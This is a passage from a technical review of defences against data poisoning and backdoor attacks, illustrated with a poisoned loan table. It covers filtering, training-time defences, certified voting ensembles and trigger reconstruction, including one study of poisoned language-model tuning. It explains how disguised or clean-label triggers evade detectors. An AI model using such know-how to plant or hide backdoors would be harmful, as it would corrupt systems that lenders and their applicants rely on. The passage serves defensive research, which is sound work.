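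Newer methods try other ways to recover the separation between poisoned and clean records. *TED-LaST* (2025) follows a record through the network's layers instead of relying on its position in a single layer, and is designed for attackers who combine several of these disguises. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the 2018 filter to models of program code, where attacks succeeded every time even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

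*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a training method that steers poisoned and clean features into separate branches of a network. In one test, the attacker optimised the poisoned images so that their features resembled clean ones, and the defence cut the attack success rate from 81% to 2%. The paper's explanation is that the disguise does not carry over when the defender trains a network without the attacker's special objective. This is encouraging for a lender that does its own training. But the attack was poor, since it left the undefended network with a clean accuracy of only 76%, and the result does not show that the defence would stop the data-only attack by Qi and colleagues.

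### Is it a backdoor or a genuine pattern?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without some assumption about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. They also showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture made a model trained on unaltered ImageNet data answer "tennis ball".

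The loan table shows that Khaddaj and colleagues are right in a strict sense. Suppose a housing charity guarantees renovation loans for tenants, and 300 of them take 60-month loans and repay. Now suppose an attacker produces exactly the same 300 rows. The two tables are identical, so any filter that uses only the table must give the same result for both, and one of those results will be wrong.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) provides similar evidence from triggers that work on models nobody has attacked. Activation Clustering could not distinguish sets of images containing such triggers from clean sets, and it scored many of the clean sets as more suspicious. An attacker can also deliberately use a natural feature as the trigger. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) includes an attack that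 uses pieces of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target class. The detector in that paper examines finished models and still assumes separability.

Filters are still useful because many attackers will use triggers that stand out. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from each of the six earlier attacks that Qi and colleagues tried. A lender also has information that is not in the table. If all 300 applications came through one broker in the same month, the lender has a reason to investigate them, and a call to the charity could settle whether the guarantee exists.

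Every defence needs an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as *s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), where *g*(*k*) is the model's average output on records with the feature when *k* other such records are in the training set. In the loan table, the model's confidence in "repaid" for a poisoned record should rise quickly as more of the other 299 poisoned records are added to the training data. For an ordinary borrower, the number of poisoned records should make little difference.

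To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each experiment. They then searched for groups of records that strongly influence one another's predictions, removed the 10% of records that appeared most often in such groups, and retrained. Across eight attacks, accuracy on images carrying the trigger returned to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by roughly 1.5 to 3 percentage points. The older filters did badly in some of these tests. In one, where 1.5% of the records were poisoned and falsely labelled, accuracy on images carrying the trigger was 20% without a defence, 31% after Spectral Signatures and still 20% after SPECTRE.

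Inverse self-paced learning, which needs less computation, did slightly better than the new method in six of the eight tests. It assumes that poisoned records do not help the model classify clean ones, and it did worse than the new method in the two tests that used a simpler clean-label attack.

The method of Khaddaj and colleagues assumes that the planted backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. If a natural feature is stronger, the method would flag that feature first and could leave the planted one in the data. The researchers defend the assumption by noting that such a natural feature would make a better backdoor than the planted one, which may be true but doesn't prevent this failure. The assumption also failed in one experiment with 5% poison, because half the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference. Using random subsets of 30% solved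 the problem, but the researchers diagnosed it by checking which images were poisoned, which a real defender can't do.

The method relies on a model's outputs rather than its internal representations, so a lender could in principle use it with gradient-boosted trees. If each model took one second to train on the loan table, training 100,000 of them would take about 28 hours on a single machine. But Khaddaj and colleagues tested it only on images, and a loan table may contain many small groups of genuine borrowers who resemble one another as closely as the attacker's 300 records do.

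## Training methods that limit what poisoned data can teach

A lender that can't tell 300 poisoned records from a small group of genuine borrowers can still train on the whole table and limit what the model learns from the suspicious records. The methods in this section require full control of the training procedure, so they can't help someone who downloads a finished model, but most need no trusted data. Voting ensembles and training with differential privacy also limit each record's influence. The next section covers them because they are designed to give provable guarantees.

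### Dropping the records that fit worst

TRIM is a defence for regression, which means predicting a number, such as an interest rate, instead of a class. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, designed it for a training set of *N* records, of which the attacker has added *p*. TRIM looks for the model *θ* and the set *I* of *n* = *N* − *p* records that together give the lowest loss:

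minimise *L*(*I*, *θ*) over all models *θ* and all sets *I* of *n* records

TRIM alternates between fitting a model and choosing which records to fit it to, because trying every possible set of *n* records would take far too long. It first fits a model to *n* random records. It then computes the error on every record, keeps the *n* records with the smallest errors and refits the model to those, repeating these steps until the loss no longer changes.

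Suppose the lender has five loans, one of them poisoned, and predicts the interest rate as *w* × risk grade. The best *w* for a set of loans is the sum of grade × rate divided by the sum of grade². If TRIM happens to start with loans B, C, D and E, then *w* = 95/45 = 2.11.

| Loan | Risk grade | Rate (%) | Predicted rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
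| C | 3 | 9 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| D | 4 | 12 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| E (poisoned) | 4 | 2 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

Loan E has the largest error, so TRIM drops it and brings back A. The new fit is *w* = 90/30 = 3, which matches all four genuine loans exactly.

An unlucky starting set can give the wrong result. If TRIM begins with A, B, C and E, then *w* is 1.67, and the error is 5.3 on the genuine loan D but only 4.7 on the poisoned loan E, so TRIM keeps E and stops. In this example, running TRIM from several starting sets and choosing the result with the lowest loss would solve the problem.

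Jagielski and colleagues prove an error bound for the best possible solution to TRIM's optimization problem. Let *α* = *p*/*n* be the ratio of poisoned to clean records. On at least a fraction 1 − *α* of the clean records, that solution's mean squared error is at most 1/(1 − *α*) times the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. For *α* = 20%, that factor is 1.25. The bound holds for any poison the attacker adds, but TRIM may stop at a worse solution, as it does from the unlucky start.

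The tests covered house prices, doses of the blood thinner Warfarin, and interest rates on the lending platform Lending Club, with poisoning rates of up to 20%. Without a defence, the strongest attack increased the error by a factor of up to 156. With TRIM, the error was never more than 1% higher than on clean data. Huber regression, a standard method that gives outliers less weight, made the error on house prices 3.3 times worse than with no defence, because the attacker's records resembled genuine ones.

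These tests gave TRIM the true number of poisoned records, which a real defender doesn't know. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* shows that guessing too low leaves poison in the data, and guessing too high removes useful genuine records. The paper's alternative, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of guesses. As the guess increases, the training loss drops steeply until the poison is removed and then levels off, and iTrim picks the guess at which it levels off. Across 26 datasets, iTrim did consistently better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%. For Warfarin, 2% poison raised the median error of seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. But this attack was probably easier to resist, since Huber regression alone was almost unaffected by it.

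All of these attacks lower accuracy, and neither paper tests a backdoor. Once a model has learned a trigger, it fits the backdoor records well, so TRIM would keep them. In the loan table, the records with the largest errors are more likely to be genuine defaulters whose applications looked safe, and TRIM would drop those instead.

### Unlearning what the model learns too early

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) makes the opposite assumption, that poisoned records are unusually easy to fit. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, each with 10% of the training images poisoned. In every case, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data (epochs).

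ABL first isolates some of the poisoned records. For 20 epochs, a record with loss *ℓ* contributes the following to the training objective, where *γ* is a threshold of 0.5:

sign(*ℓ* − *γ*) × *ℓ*

While a record's loss is above 0.5, training reduces it as usual. Below 0.5, the sign of the loss flips, so training raises it. This keeps the loss of genuine records near 0.5, but the network learns poisoned records so quickly that their loss still drops below it. The defender isolates the 1% of records with the lowest loss. Against a simple patch trigger, every isolated image was poisoned. Without the threshold, 26% were.

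The unlearning phase minimises a different quantity:

(average loss on the other records) − (average loss on the isolated records)

The minus sign makes the network worse at giving the isolated records their labels, which breaks the link between trigger and target class. Between the two phases, Li and colleagues trained the network normally on all the data for 60 epochs to restore accuracy.

Isolating 1% of the data can be enough for unlearning to work even when 10% is poisoned, because the poisoned records share a target class and usually a trigger. When Li and colleagues deleted the isolated images and retrained, the patch attack still succeeded every time, but unlearning cut its success rate to 3%. Across ten attacks, unlearning cut the average success rate from 98% to 8%, with no loss of accuracy on clean data. The hardest attack, which mixes existing features of genuine images, still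 succeeded 30% of the time. In a test with 1% of the data poisoned, six attacks succeeded between 0% and 13% of the time.

The method always isolates some of the data, even if nobody has poisoned it. Li and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on a clean copy of CIFAR-10. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, which proposes a rival defence, reports a fall from 91% to 70% with the same type of network. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on how the defender sets up the training.

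A lender would have to change at least ABL's loss threshold of 0.5. If 90% of borrowers repaid, a model that gives every applicant a 90% chance of repaying has a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 on every "repaid" record. That is already below the threshold, so ABL would start pushing up the loss on genuine records almost at once. A lower threshold might help, but the records with the lowest loss could still belong to the safest genuine borrowers. If ABL isolated 300 of these records, the unlearning phase would train the model to predict that those borrowers will default.

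### Learning representations without labels

An ordinary network learns its internal representations and its final decision together, both from the labels. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, argue that this allows the network to pull poisoned records together and tie them to the target class. Their Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD) splits the training into three stages:

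1. Remove all the labels and train the network to give similar representations to differently altered copies of the same image.
2. Freeze those layers and train only the final ones, using all the labels. Mark the records with the lowest loss as credible.
3. Remove the labels from the other records and fine-tune the whole network on both groups.

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a truck and labels it "deer". In the first stage, the network trains without labels and places the picture near other trucks. The label "deer" then fits badly in the second stage, so the picture gets a high loss and DBD removes its label. DBD treats a low loss as a sign that a record is credible, the reverse of ABL. But in a clean-label attack, the picture does show a deer, so the label fits and DBD may well mark the picture as credible.

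DBD needs no trusted data, but it requires extra training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* found that DBD took 13 times as much computation as normal training, and that accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 70%.

Part of DBD's effect comes from strong data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the data. Cropping or recolouring an image can damage the trigger so that the network doesn't learn it. Augmentation is also a modest defence by itself. Li and colleagues trained their undefended networks without augmentation because it weakens backdoors, but they used it with the defences, so it may account for some of the improvement they measured. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) notes that defences based on noisy copies typically stop weak triggers but do poorly against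 strong ones.

These methods don't carry over easily to a loan table. Adding noise to incomes would not affect a trigger made of loan purpose, term and housing status, and changing those three columns would make the record describe a different loan. DBD's second stage is also risky when one class is rare. If the lender marked the better-fitting half of its 30,000 records as credible, almost all of that half could be repaid loans, and the model would have few labelled defaults to learn from.

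### Low poisoning rates and slow-learned backdoors

Guo and colleagues tested ABL and DBD with 5% and 0.3% of the training images poisoned. They used a visible patch with false labels, a clean-label attack, and the adaptive blend attack by Qi and colleagues. The adaptive blend attack includes images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These images contradict the backdoor, so the network learns the genuine images first, whereas ABL assumes it learns the poisoned ones first.

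The table gives the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each method found at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%. The last column shows how many genuine images each method wrongly flagged. PGRL is Guo and colleagues' own defence.

| Method | Patch (5% / 0.3%) | Adaptive blend (5% / 0.3%) | Clean-label (5% / 0.3%) | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 93% / 1% | 1–5% |
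| DBD | 99% / 100% | 97% / 100% | 30% / 64% | 47–51% |
| PGRL | 99% / 100% | 96% / 86% | 93% / 93% | 2–3% |

ABL's failure at 0.3% matters because, even at that rate, the patch worked 99% of the time on an undefended network. ABL worked in Li and colleagues' test at 1%, which is the loan table's rate, but the margin may be small. DBD works at low rates but is weakest against clean-label attacks, which are the more likely kind when the lender takes its labels from its own ledger. It can also fail against false labels on other datasets. In a test on CIFAR-100, a blended trigger still succeeded 99.7% of the time against DBD.

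PGRL uses ten trusted images per class in two checks. It trains only on records whose label matches the class of trusted images they most resemble, which catches backdoors the network learns slowly. It also unlearns records that lie far from the trusted images of their own class, which catches backdoors the network learns early. Across both image collections in the study, the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time after training with PGRL, and clean accuracy stayed above 90%.

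The label check would be harder to use on loans. It steers records towards classes of equal size, and Guo and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 16% without this balancing. For very unbalanced data, they suggest using the observed class sizes instead. Even then, like the neighbour check on raw columns, it could wrongly flag genuine defaulters who resemble borrowers who repaid.

### Giving the backdoor a decoy

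A defender can also train a harmless backdoor into the model. In PDB, this overrides any backdoor that the attacker has planted, according to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025). The same paper describes CT, which adds clean records with random labels during training. These records disrupt the genuine patterns but leave the trigger's link to the target class intact, so a record is suspect if the model still predicts its label.

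PDB held the average success rate of ten attacks to about 1% in a test on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. But it used a tenth of the training data as a seed set, and accuracy on unpoisoned data fell from 91% to 83%.

These figures come from *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, which proposes Trapping and Removing (TR), a method that needs no trusted data. TR adds a small shortcut branch that runs from the input to the final classifier, parallel to the main network. In the first few epochs, the shortcut learns the backdoor more readily than the main network does, because a trigger is simpler than the features that distinguish real objects. After training, the defender deletes the shortcut and keeps the main network.

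The shortcut also learns some easy genuine images, which the main branch would otherwise never learn. TR therefore combines the predictions of the two branches with weights that depend on their uncertainty:

*P* = *w*ₘ*P*ₘ + *w*ₛ*P*ₛ, with *w*ₘ = *E*ₘ/(*E*ₘ + *E*ₛ) and *w*ₛ = 1 − *w*ₘ

Here *m* stands for the main branch, *s* for the shortcut, and *E* for the entropy of a branch's prediction, which is high when the branch is unsure. When the shortcut is confident about an image, the main branch gets more weight so that it can learn the image too. On its own, this weighting would also let the main branch learn the backdoor. Four extra loss terms prevent that by pushing the branches towards different features and different predictions.

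In the same test, TR reduced every attack's success rate to about 1% or less and lowered accuracy on unpoisoned data by less than one percentage point. Training took 27% longer than normal. TR also worked at a lower poisoning rate. When 1% of the data used to fine-tune a large image model was poisoned, TR reduced the success rate from 97% to 1%. But TR depends on all four of its extra terms, and removing any one of them raised the average success rate across five attacks from 0.5% to at least 30%.

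In two further tests, the attackers knew about TR. One attacker optimised the trigger to keep the network uncertain about poisoned images, and the other to stop the shortcut from learning them. TR cut both attacks' success rates from nearly 100% to almost zero. Like the disguised features in the paper's other test, the optimised triggers apparently lost much of their effect in a new training run. The tests are therefore little evidence about a trigger that stays hard to learn in any run, such as one that relies on contradictory records.

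TR also depends on the genuine task being harder to learn than the backdoor. That is plausible for photographs, where the shortcut had only about 10% accuracy on clean images, no better than guessing among ten classes. But a loan table may contain simple rules that are genuine and valuable, such as a link between missed payments and default. The shortcut could learn those rules as easily as the trigger, and the lender would delete them along with the backdoor.

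## Guarantees against a limited number of poisoned records

Unlike most of the defences described so far, a certified defence comes with a mathematical proof about the model's answer to a particular input, such as a loan application. The proof gives a number *r* and shows that changing *r* or fewer training records cannot alter that answer, whatever the attacker writes in them or knows about the defence.

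Researchers usually report certified accuracy at *r*. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) define it in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certificate covers at least *r* poisoned records. If a model gets 90 of 100 test applications right, and 60 of those 90 have certificates that cover at least 20 poisoned records, its certified accuracy at *r* = 20 is 60%. The other 30 correct answers may also withstand 20 poisoned records, but their certificates don't guarantee it.

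Unlike Steinhardt and colleagues' upper bounds on average loss, a certificate for a single input can rule out a backdoor if the lender calculates it for an application that carries the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool a model trained on clean data.

### Splitting the table and taking a vote

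Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain a certificate by limiting how many models each record can reach:

1. Assign every record to one of *k* groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the record's contents into a number. Adding or removing other records never changes a record's group.
2. Train one model on each group, without using anything from the other groups.
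3. Let all *k* models vote on a new application and return the answer with the most votes. A fixed order of the classes settles ties.

An inserted record lands in one group, so it can change at most one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning class *A* to the runner-up *B*. After *r* insertions, *A* still has at least *n*_A − *r* votes, and *B* has at most *n*_B + *r*. The answer therefore stays the same for any number of insertions up to

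*r* = ⌊(*n*_A − *n*_B − *t*)/2⌋

where *t* is 0 if *A* wins ties and 1 if *B* does, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, *B* is the rival with the highest *n*_B + *t*.

Deleting a record also affects one group. Altering a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new contents may move the record to a different group, which can change two models' votes. A certificate of 50 therefore covers 50 insertions but only 25 alterations.

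The lender can use this result even if its table is already poisoned. If the table contains at most *r* inserted records, deleting them would give the clean table. The proof covers those deletions too, so an ensemble trained on the clean table would have given the same answer.

The next table applies the formula to the lender's 30,000 records, of which 3,000 are defaults. It assumes that the winning class also wins ties. Otherwise, every certificate is one lower.

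| Groups | Records per group | Defaults per group | Insertions covered, unanimous vote | Alterations covered, unanimous vote | Insertions covered, 80/20 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 30 | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 600 | 50 | 5 | 300 | 150 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3 | 500 | 250 | 300 |
| 1,200 | 25 | 2–3 | 600 | 300 | 360 |

With 100 groups, the lender can't certify any answer against the attacker's 300 records. If the attacker inserted them, the lender needs at least 600 groups and a unanimous vote, or 1,000 groups if a fifth of the models disagree. If the attacker altered 300 existing records, the lender needs 1,200 groups even with a unanimous vote. Since the attacker wants the answer "repaid", the lender should count ties as "defaulted".

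These are worst-case figures, because the proof assumes that one poisoned record is enough to teach a model the trigger. If the 300 poisoned records were spread over 100 groups, each group would contain about three, which may not be enough.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

With more groups, the certificate can cover more insertions or deletions, but each model has fewer records to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

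| Dataset (training images) | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | *r* at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| GTSRB (39,209) | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, adding groups made the certificates smaller because the models became so weak that their votes were split between classes. A certificate of nine images on CIFAR-10 covers less than 0.02% of the training set.

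The MNIST models with 50 images each are the closest match to a lender with 600 groups, but digits are much easier to tell apart than good and bad borrowers. A model trained on 50 loans, five of them defaults, may predict "repaid" for nearly everyone. Certified accuracy would not reveal this failure, because a model that approves every applicant has a certified accuracy of 90% at any *r*, as no poisoned record can change its predictions. The lender should calculate certified accuracy separately for borrowers who defaulted.

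The models must also share nothing that depends on the training data. Levine and Feizi had to correct existing code that rescaled each subset with constants calculated from the whole training set. A lender could easily make the same mistake by computing column averages or category codes on the full table before splitting it, which could let one poisoned record influence every model.

The defence reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn its internal representations from all the images, without labels, and use its own group's labels only for the final decision. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, this version classified 89% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 50% at 392 flipped labels. It wouldn't protect the loan table, because the attacker there writes the trigger into the columns.

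*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the same voting scheme by using every record in several models, in a fixed pattern, and guarantees predictions against more poisoned records. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues from an unproved conjecture that both voting schemes are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as few records as possible. If the conjecture is right, a lender would gain more from models that learn well from 50 loans than from a better voting scheme.

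*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) shows how much an ensemble's accuracy depends on its models. On a citation network, plain partitioning into 100 groups reduced accuracy to just over 20%, and the paper's method generally restored it to 70–80%. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the ensemble's individual models, rather than treating them as black boxes, to measure how well the ensemble withstands false labels.

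A vote may resist real attacks much better than its certificate guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that manipulated 10% of the data used to tune a language model. At the lower of two randomness settings, the attack succeeded 9–36% of the time against a single model, depending on the attack's subject, and less than 2% of the time against a vote of 20 models. A vote of 20 models can be certified against at most ten insertions, so the certificate would not have covered an attack of this size.

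### Voting over random samples

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the table, drawn with replacement, so a record can appear in several samples or in none. If the samples are small, most of them contain no poisoned records. Jia, Cao and Gong used this to derive a certificate that works with any type of model.

Let *n* be the number of training records, *m* the size of each sample, and *g* the gap between the winning class's share of the votes and the runner-up's. Apart from a negligible rounding term, the answer cannot change as long as

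- *r* < *n* × ((1 + *g*)^(1/*m*) − 1), if the attacker only inserts records
- *r* < *n* × (1 − (1 − *g*/2)^(1/*m*)), if the attacker alters them.

Suppose the lender draws samples of 50 loans and 90% of the models vote for the winner, so *g* = 0.8. The certificate then covers 354 insertions or 304 alterations. With 600 fixed groups of the same size and the same 90/10 vote, Deep Partition Aggregation covers only 240 insertions or 120 alterations. One reason is that an attacker who knows the hash function can place each poisoned record in a different group, but cannot control random draws, so some samples will contain several poisoned records and others none.

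These formulas require the vote shares over all possible samples, which the lender can only estimate. Jia, Cao and Gong trained 1,000 models and used estimates cautious enough to keep the chance of any wrong certificate in the whole test set to at most 0.1%. This caution makes the certificates smaller. Levine and Feizi report larger median certificates than bagging on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

With samples of 100 images, bagging reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST at *r* = 100. On a smaller set of 13,007 training images of ones and sevens, it reached 96.95% at *r* = 50. Jia, Cao and Gong also prove that no larger certificate is possible without further assumptions about the models.

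All the figures so far treat each test input separately, as if the attacker could choose a fresh set of poisoned records for each one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, instead calculate how many answers a single poisoned table could change at once. They also replace the random draws with a hash-based scheme that limits how many samples each record can appear in.

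### Adding noise to hide the trigger

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) assumes a limit on the size of the trigger as well as the number of poisoned records. It makes many copies of the training data, adds different random noise to each, and trains a model on every copy. Each model also adds a fixed noise vector to the input it classifies, and the models vote. If the noise is large compared with the trigger, adding or removing the trigger hardly changes the noisy data the models receive.

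This approach is called randomised smoothing. If the attacker puts the same change into *r* records, the certificate holds as long as

size of the change < *σ*/(2√*r*) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p*_A and *p*_B are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the top two classes. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across all columns.

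In the loan table, writing the trigger into a record can change three yes/no columns from 0 to 1, a change of size √3, or 1.73. With *σ* = 0.5 and a 90/10 vote, the certificate covers changes of size up to 0.64 in one poisoned record, or up to 0.04 in each of 300. Even changing a single column in one record exceeds the limit, because that change has size 1. To cover 300 records with the full trigger, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 23 in columns where "yes" and "no" differ by 1, and no model could learn anything useful from data that noisy.

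The published tests used very faint triggers, with a size of 0.1. Weber and colleagues measured certified accuracy only on inputs for which the attack had succeeded against an ordinary model. Certified accuracy was 23–24% on MNIST, 24–25% on CIFAR-10 and 9–16% on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs. On Spambase, a table describing 4,601 emails in 57 columns, it was 33–42% with a nearest-neighbour model, and accuracy on ordinary emails fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%. But the proof compares training with and without the trigger while keeping the labels unchanged, so it doesn't cover the effect of false labels. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also found the approach feasible in theory but limited in effectiveness.

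*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines noise with bagging. A random sample contains only a few poisoned records, so hiding them takes much less noise. In the loan table, two samples of 50 records would together contain one poisoned record on average. On handwritten ones and sevens with triggers of size 1, RAB had no certified accuracy at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, whereas the combined method still had more than 45% at a rate of 2%.

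Combining bagging with noise requires thousands of models, including 10,000 for the MNIST digits. Its advantage over plain bagging shrinks as the attacker makes larger changes. On MNIST, the two certificates were nearly the same once the attacker could change each image by 2 instead of 1. Since switching a category is a large change, a lender would probably gain little from adding noise to its samples.

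### Differentially private training

Differential privacy was designed to protect the people in a dataset, but it also limits the effect of poisoned records. Training is *ε*-differentially private if changing one record can multiply the probability of any set of possible models by at most *e*^*ε*. Training algorithms achieve this by adding random noise, and a smaller *ε* requires more noise.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply the definition once for each poisoned record. Let *J* be the expected value of a cost that the attacker wants to reduce, such as the chance that the trained model rejects a certain applicant. After the attacker has changed *r* records,

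*J*(poisoned) ≥ *e*^(−*rε*) × *J*(clean)

Suppose that *ε* = 0.1 and that a model trained on clean data would reject the applicant with a probability of 95%. With five poisoned records in the training data, the probability of rejection is at least 58%, and with ten it is at least 35%. With 300, the lower bound is practically zero. Keeping that bound above 50% with 300 poisoned records would require an *ε* of about 0.002, which would add so much noise that the model probably couldn't learn from the table.

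Ma, Zhu and Hsu also built attacks on private training and confirmed that these work when the attacker can change enough records. The attacks did less damage than the bound allows, so the real protection may be stronger than the bound. But in the comparison by Jia, Cao and Gong, the bound alone gave a far weaker guarantee than bagging. At *r* = 50 on ones and sevens, private training with *ε* = 0.3 had a certified accuracy of 0%, compared with 96.95% for bagging.

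Many practical algorithms meet only a looser definition, which allows a small extra probability *δ*. This weakens the guarantee, and enough poisoned records may reduce the attacker's cost to zero.

### Nearest neighbours and decision trees

A nearest-neighbour classifier already takes a vote among the training records most similar to the new input. An inserted record displaces at most one of these neighbours, so it changes at most one vote from *A* to *B*. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the certificate is again half the voting margin, with the same treatment of ties. An altered record counts only once here, because there are no groups for it to move between.

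The best version counts all records within a fixed distance of the input. On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned images, its certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than Deep Partition Aggregation's. Counting this way also makes it possible to certify several inputs together, which is useful because an attacker with three poisoned records might be able to change either of two answers but not both.

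The loan table's uneven classes are a problem for this method too. With 1,000 neighbours, guaranteeing a prediction against 300 poisoned records requires a vote of about 800 to 200. Many good borrowers will have 800 neighbours who repaid. But to certify a prediction of "defaulted", which the attacker wants to overturn, the lender would need 800 defaulters among the 1,000 nearest records, and the whole table contains only 3,000 defaulters.

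*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) certifies predictions from an ordinarily trained decision tree, without a vote among several models. Its tool, Antidote, assumes that the attacker added up to *r* records and checks whether removing any *r* or fewer records could change the prediction for a given input. It tracks the range of possible counts along the input's path through the tree, which avoids training a new tree for every possible removal. In the paper's example, seven of the nine records at the end of a path belong to the same class. Removing any two leaves that class with at least five of the remaining seven, so the prediction cannot change.

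The tool works best with shallow trees and yes/no columns. On greyscale images of ones and sevens, it certified 38 of 100 test images at *r* = 64 with trees two questions deep. With trees three questions deep, every attempt timed out, even at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. When the pixels were reduced to black or white, it certified 52 of 100 at *r* = 64 with trees three questions deep. Drews and colleagues also tested medical tables with a few hundred records, where a poisoning rate of 0.5% means only two or three records.

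### Proofs for ordinary training, and the gap for boosted trees

Recent work tries to certify models trained on the whole dataset in the usual way. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits on how far poisoning can affect the result of gradient-based training, which adjusts a model's weights step by step, as in neural networks. Its certificates are valid, but it can fail to certify models that are robust. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a method that certifies a model if and only if it is robust to the attacks considered.

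*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) looks for the smallest set of training labels that would have to change to alter one prediction. Its example is an applicant who poisons the data to get a loan approved. A rejected applicant could also use such a set to contest the decision if some of its labels turned out to be wrong. The paper doesn't cover triggers.

Gradient-boosted trees don't train this way, despite the similar name, and Antidote handles only a single tree. *Timber!* (2024) found no robust training method designed for ensembles of decision trees, although general methods such as bagging can be applied to them. In their 2026 review of proofs for particular types of model, Rose and Oprea mention single trees, nearest neighbours and neural networks but not boosted trees.

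A lender that wants certificates can still use boosted trees as the models that vote in bagging or Deep Partition Aggregation, since neither proof depends on how those models work. For Deep Partition Aggregation, the lender must also fix the order of the records and the random seed, so that the same group of loans always produces the same model.

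## Detecting a backdoor in a finished model or in its inputs

A lender that buys a trained model from a contractor has only the model and perhaps a few hundred trusted records, so it can't filter the training data or train an ensemble on separate parts of it. High accuracy on the trusted records doesn't rule out a backdoor. The lender can examine the model before using it, or check each application as it arrives once the model is in use. Researchers developed most of these tests for image classifiers, and some can't work on a model with only two classes.

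### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. Making a model read any handwritten digit as a 7 normally takes changes to much of the image. If the model has a backdoor for 7, a small patch is enough. The defender needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled images, and proceeds as follows:

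1. Pick a class and suppose that it is the attacker's target.
2. Search for the smallest single change that makes the model assign almost all the images to that class.
3. Repeat the search for every other class.
4. Flag any class whose change is abnormally small.

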